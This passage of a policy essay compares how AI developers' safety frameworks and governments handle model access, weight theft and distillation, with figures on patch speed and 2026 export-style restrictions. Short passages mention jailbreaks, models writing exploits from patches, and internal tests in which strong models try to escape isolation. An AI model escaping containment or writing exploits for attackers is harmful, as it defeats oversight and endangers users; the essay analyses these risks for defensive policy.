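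Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced. That count alone doesn't show whether the other flaws were of little use to attackers or defenders fixed them in time.

### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a device only once someone installs it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a patch now exists, but the makers and owners of those devices still have to install it.

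A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But Firefox's code and the changes to it are public. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The victim had to click only once. When attackers have such a model, users need to install each fix before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals.

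The value of a delay therefore depends on how fast people repair their systems. In this invented example, every system starts out vulnerable and owners repair half of the remaining systems every three months. After *t* months, the share still vulnerable is

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 3).

The table gives this share when an open-weight model catches up. It also covers two slower cases, one where the patch takes two months to appear and one where owners need a year to repair each half.

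| Open-weight model catches up after | Half repaired every 3 months | The same, but the patch takes 2 months to appear | Half repaired every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 40% | 63% | 79% |
| 7 months | 20% | 31% | 67% |
| 9 months | 12.5% | 20% | 59% |

With fast repairs, extending the delay from four months to seven protects another 20% of systems, and extending it to nine protects another 7.5%. But the speed of repair matters more than the length of the delay, since a four-month delay with fast repairs leaves fewer systems unprotected than a nine-month delay with slow ones. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by holding a model back a little longer.

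How much the remaining vulnerable systems matter also depends on the attacker. If 100,000 systems were vulnerable at the start, 12,500 would still be vulnerable after nine months of fast repairs. That is plenty for a criminal gang that will extort anyone it can. But a state that wants to break into one particular ministry cares only whether that ministry has installed the patch.

### Why delay buys less in biology

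Software has an unusual advantage in defence because once someone finds a flaw and writes a patch, the software's maker can copy the patch to millions of computers at almost no cost. A model that finds flaws can therefore make software safer before attackers get a similar model.

Defenders have no comparable fix when a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists may learn which weakness in the human body the pathogen would exploit, but they can't remove that weakness. They would have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment, and it might not work against a different pathogen. Chemical weapons are similar, since people remain vulnerable to a poison even after doctors understand it.

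Other defences work against many pathogens at once. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health services can try to detect unusual outbreaks earlier. Better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment also help. But these measures take years to build, so a delay of a few months changes little. To use another invented number, if they halved the world's vulnerability every ten years, 98% of it would remain after four months and 95% after nine.

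Delay still reduces risk. If there were a 1% chance per year that someone would use a model's help to carry out a biological attack, keeping the model from attackers for six months would avoid a risk of about 0.5%. After the delay, however, the yearly risk would be almost the same as it would have been without it. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the delay to reduce the later risk.

It is also unclear how long a delay in biology would last. AISI warns that the lag in other abilities cannot be inferred from its cybersecurity results. It could be shorter or longer. An open-weight model that crossed the threshold would stay available permanently. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions both biological and cyber abilities among the dangers of models whose safeguards users can remove.

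Restrictions can slow work on the defences that would make a delay useful, since Fable's limits on virology questions also apply to people working on vaccines. Letting vetted researchers use the full model could reduce this problem, but it would not lead to quick fixes the way it can in software.

### Wide access for defenders or a longer delay?

Anthropic made a strong case for wide access in June, writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Attackers will get similar tools within months whatever any one developer does, so defenders who wait for access lose part of a short head start.

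The case for delay is that a wide release could immediately give attackers the same ability to find flaws as defenders, who need time to repair what they find. Giving more people the model also does little for maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. If so, a delay during which repairs continue may help defenders more than thousands of additional scans.

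A developer may not be able to sustain such a delay for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after writing that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. The company may have finished its safeguards quickly, or it may have accepted more risk than its earlier statement implied.

The disagreement is partly about who would get access. Organisations such as Mozilla that can fix their own code and send out updates should have a model early, because they can turn its findings into protection within weeks. Maintainers of small open-source projects need help checking reports and writing patches. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches, which would probably help maintainers more than another list of flaws. A hospital with old equipment may benefit most from having someone install the updates.

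A restriction should also loosen as open-weight models improve. If GLM-5.3 can already do a task, refusing it to honest users of Fable does little to stop attackers. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly reflected this, since they were stricter about finding flaws that other widely available models could not find.

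## Do company safety frameworks and governments treat access and weight security together?

Company safety frameworks and governments mostly treat access and weight security separately. Of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only Anthropic applies the same written test to the theft of a model and to its use through an account. For the more serious thresholds, it recommends that test to the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set separate requirements for guarding weights and for releasing models. In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, but this didn't make the weights harder to steal. European rules require protection against both misuse and theft.

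To judge public access and weight security by one standard, a developer would pick an adversary and a harm, then ask whether its model makes that adversary more likely to cause that harm by any route, including stealing the weights or using the public version. If the developer used separate standards, it might protect the weights against a foreign intelligence agency but design the public version with only amateurs in mind, and the agency could then use the model by opening an account.

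### What a crossed threshold requires

The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy discussed here is 3.4, from July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in September 2026 but still used its thresholds to classify Astra that month.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
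| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of a model that could help people with basic training or modest means make chemical or biological weapons | Existing ASL-3 protections | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | "Security Level 2+", slightly above RAND's SL2 |
| Release of that model | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks | Misuse safeguards that meet the High standard | A review must find the remaining risk acceptable |
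| A model that could greatly help with cyberattacks | No such threshold in the policy's main table | High: as above, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. Critical: stop development until standards exist | As above |
| Are weight security and release set separately? | No, one argument has to cover both | Yes | Yes, but a model must satisfy both |
| Is the assumed adversary the same? | Yes | Not necessarily | Largely for chemical and biological weapons, less so for cyberattacks |

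OpenAI and Google DeepMind both protect the weights first and add misuse safeguards later. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High in biology needs stronger weight protection immediately, but needs misuse safeguards only "before external deployment". Google DeepMind likewise requires its review of misuse safeguards for outside release, but not for internal use or further development. This order is sensible, because outsiders can't sign up to use a model before its release. It becomes a problem if the company protects the weights against an adversary but ignores that adversary when it reviews the release.

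Anthropic addresses access and weight security together for known chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A developer could not satisfy this by securing the weights but selling a version that anyone can jailbreak, or by building excellent classifiers but leaving the weights on a poorly defended server.

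Google DeepMind also requires both access safeguards and weight security to be adequate before it accepts a model's risk. But it assesses them separately, so two risks that are each acceptable could together exceed what the company would accept.

### Which adversary the companies have in mind

Google DeepMind considers access and theft together, as two ways the same people could misuse a model. It defines misuse as people using the dangerous abilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" (exfiltrated means stolen) to cause harm. For each ability, it then asks who would gain most and whether those people could steal the model.

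For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind expects people with low to medium resources to gain most. Such people are unlikely to be as skilled at stealing weights as RAND's third class of attacker, which includes cybercrime syndicates. Google DeepMind therefore recommends Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's SL2. These can include background checks, teams that look for disloyal employees, and round-the-clock security staff. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new level an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

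This reasoning is weak because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A syndicate with no interest in biology could steal a model and sell it, or an activist could publish it, and the amateurs would then have a copy without classifiers. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are so hard to build.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model, yet recommends the same Security Level 2+. It reasons that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and that society could adapt, so the harm to innovation from higher security is "likely not warranted". This argument depends on defenders working quickly, and many have not done so so far. Maintainers of open-source software had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Defenders also need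 to know that they face a new danger, but a state that steals a model has good reason to hide the theft.

Anthropic raises the assumed adversary along with the model's ability, and does so for both channels at once:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The adversary is an individual or a small team. Developers need safeguards that are hard to get past reliably, and precautions against opportunistic theft.
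- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The adversary is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic thinks this probably requires security close to RAND's SL4.
- **Automated research.** The adversary is any team of users, "including those backed by top-tier states". Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4, and wants protection against malicious employees up to and including the chief executive.

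The security level Anthropic suggests for automated research looks low for the adversary it names. A model that could replace a top research team would surely justify a top-priority state operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop. The test for account access has a similar gap. Anthropic wants even well-resourced adversaries to be unlikely to jailbreak a model "reliably", but a state that needs only one answer may accept a method that works once in fifty attempts.

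Anthropic's own plans are more modest than its recommendations. If a model could help create new weapons, the company would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It doesn't commit to SL4. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways of protecting weights from the best-resourced attackers, and wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to report them.

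Anthropic says it can't follow the recommendations alone because the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers might determine the pace of development. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but it means that the only joint standard in any of the frameworks is largely an aim.

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's joint standard also omits the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which caused most of the trouble in 2026. The table covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic restricted Mythos largely because of its skill at hacking, but the table had no threshold for deciding what protection the weights needed or when Anthropic could release the model.

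OpenAI considers people who might misuse its models separately from people who might steal the weights. For misuse, it considers professional hackers who automate attacks and terrorists who ask a model to solve problems with a biological weapon. For each plausible route to severe harm, it must show at least one of three things: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI describes its method for weight security as similar but "focused on the relevant security threat models". That wording does not require OpenAI to assume that the two groups are equally capable.

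### Abilities that OpenAI guards but need not restrict

OpenAI's rules for models that speed up AI research separate access from weight security most clearly. A model reaches High in this category if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires High security for the weights, but no safeguards against misuse.

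GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, has reached this level. The framework requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft partly because it can accelerate AI research, but doesn't require OpenAI to keep customers from using that ability. The model has other safeguards because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

OpenAI's stated reason is that it expects to need very large investments in safety and security by the time a model can improve itself without people, and wants to make significant progress on them at the earlier level. That explains why it protects the weights early, but not why a hostile state with a subscription would be less of a concern than one with a stolen copy. A better defence is that research takes many requests, which OpenAI can limit and monitor on an account but not on a stolen copy.

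Google DeepMind also reserves its highest level of weight security for models with advanced AI research ability. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that could do the work of any team of its AI researchers at a similar cost. Unlike OpenAI, it requires a review before outside release and before high-risk internal use. The review focuses mainly on whether the model might misbehave, but also covers measures against large-scale misuse.

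### The missing standard for Critical

OpenAI's framework does treat access and weight security together for a model at the Critical level. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified both safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and both apply during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text doesn't contain that standard. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

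Astra arrived while the rewrite was still under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had tightened its security for the model and paused only the work that fell short of the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed".

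Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on whether those announcements count as specifying a standard. They list real improvements to both access controls and weight security, but outsiders can't tell from a list of measures taken for one model how strong a measure has to be, which thief or customer it should stop, or what result would have prevented Astra's release. A company that writes the standard while preparing the launch can also fit the standard to the model.

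OpenAI's practice has since moved towards a joint review. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and at each stage OpenAI asks whether the protections together are enough for the model's "capabilities and access". During research, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems.

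This process is closer to a single standard, because OpenAI considers what a model can do and who can access it together. However, OpenAI designed it mainly after the attack on Hugging Face, and much of it concerns a model that misbehaves by itself. Isolating a model to prevent its escape may also make its weights harder to steal, but the adversaries and tests are different.

OpenAI links access and security more directly for vetted customers. Its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* sets out the principle that more powerful or more permissive capabilities call for stronger vetting and security. The physical keys and approved network addresses in the Daybreak programme follow from this principle. The principle applies to the customer's account, but doesn't make the protection of OpenAI's own weights depend on how many customers it serves.

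### Lower standards when a rival is less careful

All three companies consider what other developers have already released. Google DeepMind does so for both access and weight security. It may accept a release more readily if another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, and it may accept weaker protection for the weights if that protection matches what other developers apply to similar models.

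This makes sense when the other model is open-weight, because attackers can already download a model with that ability. Comparing security with competitors' is less convincing when their models are closed. If two companies guard similar weights equally badly, each can cite the other's weak security to justify its own, but a state would still gain a great deal by stealing either company's weights.

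OpenAI may lower a safeguard in response to a rival only if it confirms that the rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, judges that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve a decision that relies heavily on a comparison with a rival. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer approve the company's risk reports, which cover both safeguards and weight security. Even a company with separate rules for safeguards and weight security can therefore weigh them together, but only because the same people make the final decision.

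### What the security levels leave out

RAND's scale leaves out misuse through accounts and covers distillation only partly, mainly through SL3's limits on customers' requests, so none of these frameworks can use it as a joint standard for access and weight security. Those limits make it slower to collect millions of answers, but an adversary who needs only a few thousand harmless answers could stay below almost any limit a paying customer would tolerate.

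None of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds call for SL3. RAND lists specific measures as benchmarks for each level, though it warned that they were not a complete standard. Google DeepMind aligns itself only with the goals and principles of the levels, not with these measures. So two companies can both claim a level without taking the same precautions against customers who copy a model.

Work towards SL5 has begun to cover customer access, though mainly as a route by which weights could escape. The narrow gateways that luiscosio and his colleagues have been prototyping could stop someone from smuggling out terabytes of weights. But a working exploit may be only a few kilobytes long, so the model could still send one to a customer. Distillation from a small set of short answers might also remain possible.

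### The restrictions of June 2026

In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order created a voluntary framework for the federal government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before their public release. In late June, the government was still working out the details.

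Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, the government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone.

On 26 June, the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 so that Anthropic could return it to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in Anthropic's words, quoted by AsiaOne. Fable 5, which had tighter safeguards, stayed offline until July. This order is easier to explain if officials cared mainly about who would use a model than if they were judging how much harm each version could do, since they could approve a short list of power companies but not every paying customer.

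OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same day at the administration's request. It released the model only to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, and didn't name them. According to OpenAI, Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's risk threshold. The government was therefore applying a stricter test than OpenAI's framework did, or at least a different one.

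Both companies complied but objected. OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", and called the restriction a temporary step towards a wider release within weeks. Anthropic disputed the evidence about Fable, arguing that weaker models could find the flaws that had alarmed officials. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the government's action had a factual basis.

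Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The administration's allies blamed Anthropic for the alarm. David Sacks, who by then co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyberweapon. Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the warning.

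A government may reasonably want to look at a model that finds flaws in critical systems before millions of people can use it, so Trahan's complaint is stronger than the claim that the government had no reason to act. Companies can't prepare for a test they don't know, and customers that lose access overnight can't tell what they would have to prove to regain it.

### Using a model as a kind of export

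The government treated the use of a model as something like an export when it barred foreign nationals. American export rules already work this way for some technology. If a company shows controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat that as an export to the person's home country.

The comparison fits weights well, because a foreign engineer who copies them can take the whole model home, as he could a blueprint. It fits API access less well, because the customer receives only answers. Some answers, such as an exploit for a flaw in a power company's software, are as dangerous as controlled technology, but others, such as a repair to the customer's own code, are harmless. A ban on foreign users blocks both kinds, while a classifier or a vetting programme is meant to distinguish between them.

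Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order cut off hospitals in allied countries and foreign engineers at American companies, but it would not have excluded an American recruited by a foreign agency. A ban like this mostly removes honest foreign users and careless foreign criminals.

The government's restrictions on use did little to protect the weights from theft, because Anthropic still had to store them while Fable was offline. If officials believed that foreign use of the model was dangerous enough to stop within days, they had at least as much reason to ask how well Anthropic was protecting the weights from foreign intelligence services.

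### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

The US government's approach to distillation focuses on the people who copy a model. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, in April 2026, and the government has also threatened sanctions over it.

Sanctions treat distillation as a form of theft, although the copier obtains the model's outputs through accounts and often pays for them. Sanctions could be effective against a large AI company because it needs chips, investors and foreign customers. It also usually has to release a product to benefit from the copying, and investigators can examine that product.

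Sanctions are much less useful against the other adversaries. A criminal who trains an open-weight model on a few thousand answers has no business for the government to sanction, and an intelligence agency will not release the model it makes. Sanctions also come after the copying, so if a company has already published its model's weights, punishing it won't remove the ability from anyone who has downloaded them. Officials would also first have to show that a particular company copied a model and benefited from it, and how much Chinese companies gained is still disputed.

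The company frameworks do little to address distillation through harmless answers, because their release tests are mostly about harmful ones. At OpenAI, for instance, testers try to make a model give dangerous help and measure how often it refuses. Such a test would not flag a distiller's questions about ordinary chemistry, even though harmless answers can transfer part of a dangerous ability. OpenAI's requirement to address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm is broad enough to cover this kind of distillation. OpenAI has itself acknowledged the danger, so it could reasonably add a test of how much a student model learns from its public product's answers.

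### European and Californian rules

European rules require protection against both theft and misuse. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the EU's code of practice and a Californian law. According to the framework, the EU requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks their models create, including misuse, and to give the models adequate cybersecurity protection.

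OpenAI's document defines risk broadly enough for a joint standard on access and weight security. It counts foreseeable risks of severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, including material help with a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because the definition covers both storage and use, the same threshold applies whether an attacker steals the weights or uses the model through an account.

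OpenAI deals with access and weight security in separate chapters. It sorts models into three tiers by what they could help someone do, and won't release one whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds further protection. The security chapter describes encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs for unreleased weights, within a programme that follows ISO 27001 and related standards. Companies of every kind use those standards to manage information security, and the standards don't cover which AI weights a foreign state would most want.

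Requiring both protections is still an improvement on the approach the US took in June, which covered only how models are used. A European regulator can ask a developer about its safeguards on use and the security of its servers in the same inquiry. But the developer could comply with both duties while assuming a different adversary for each, so whether the protections match depends largely on the developer.

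### One adversary, three routes

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency wants an exploit for a hardened browser, and a leading American model can write one. If the agency tries to steal the model's weights, it faces whatever security level the developer has chosen. Google DeepMind's level is not mainly meant to stop states, and Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold that would set a security level.

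If the agency opens an account, the developer applies a different test, based on how often its safeguards fail and how well it vets customers. The June order would have shut out officers who admitted their nationality, but the government has since lifted it. If the agency instead collects the model's answers to programming questions to train its own model, it faces limits on accounts and requests, and American sanctions would do little to deter it.

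The exploit could do the same damage in all three cases. Anthropic's recommendations would call for assessing theft and account use together if the agency wanted a new biological weapon or an automated research team. OpenAI now reviews capability and access together as a model approaches release. To get the exploit, the agency can look for whichever route its target has protected least.
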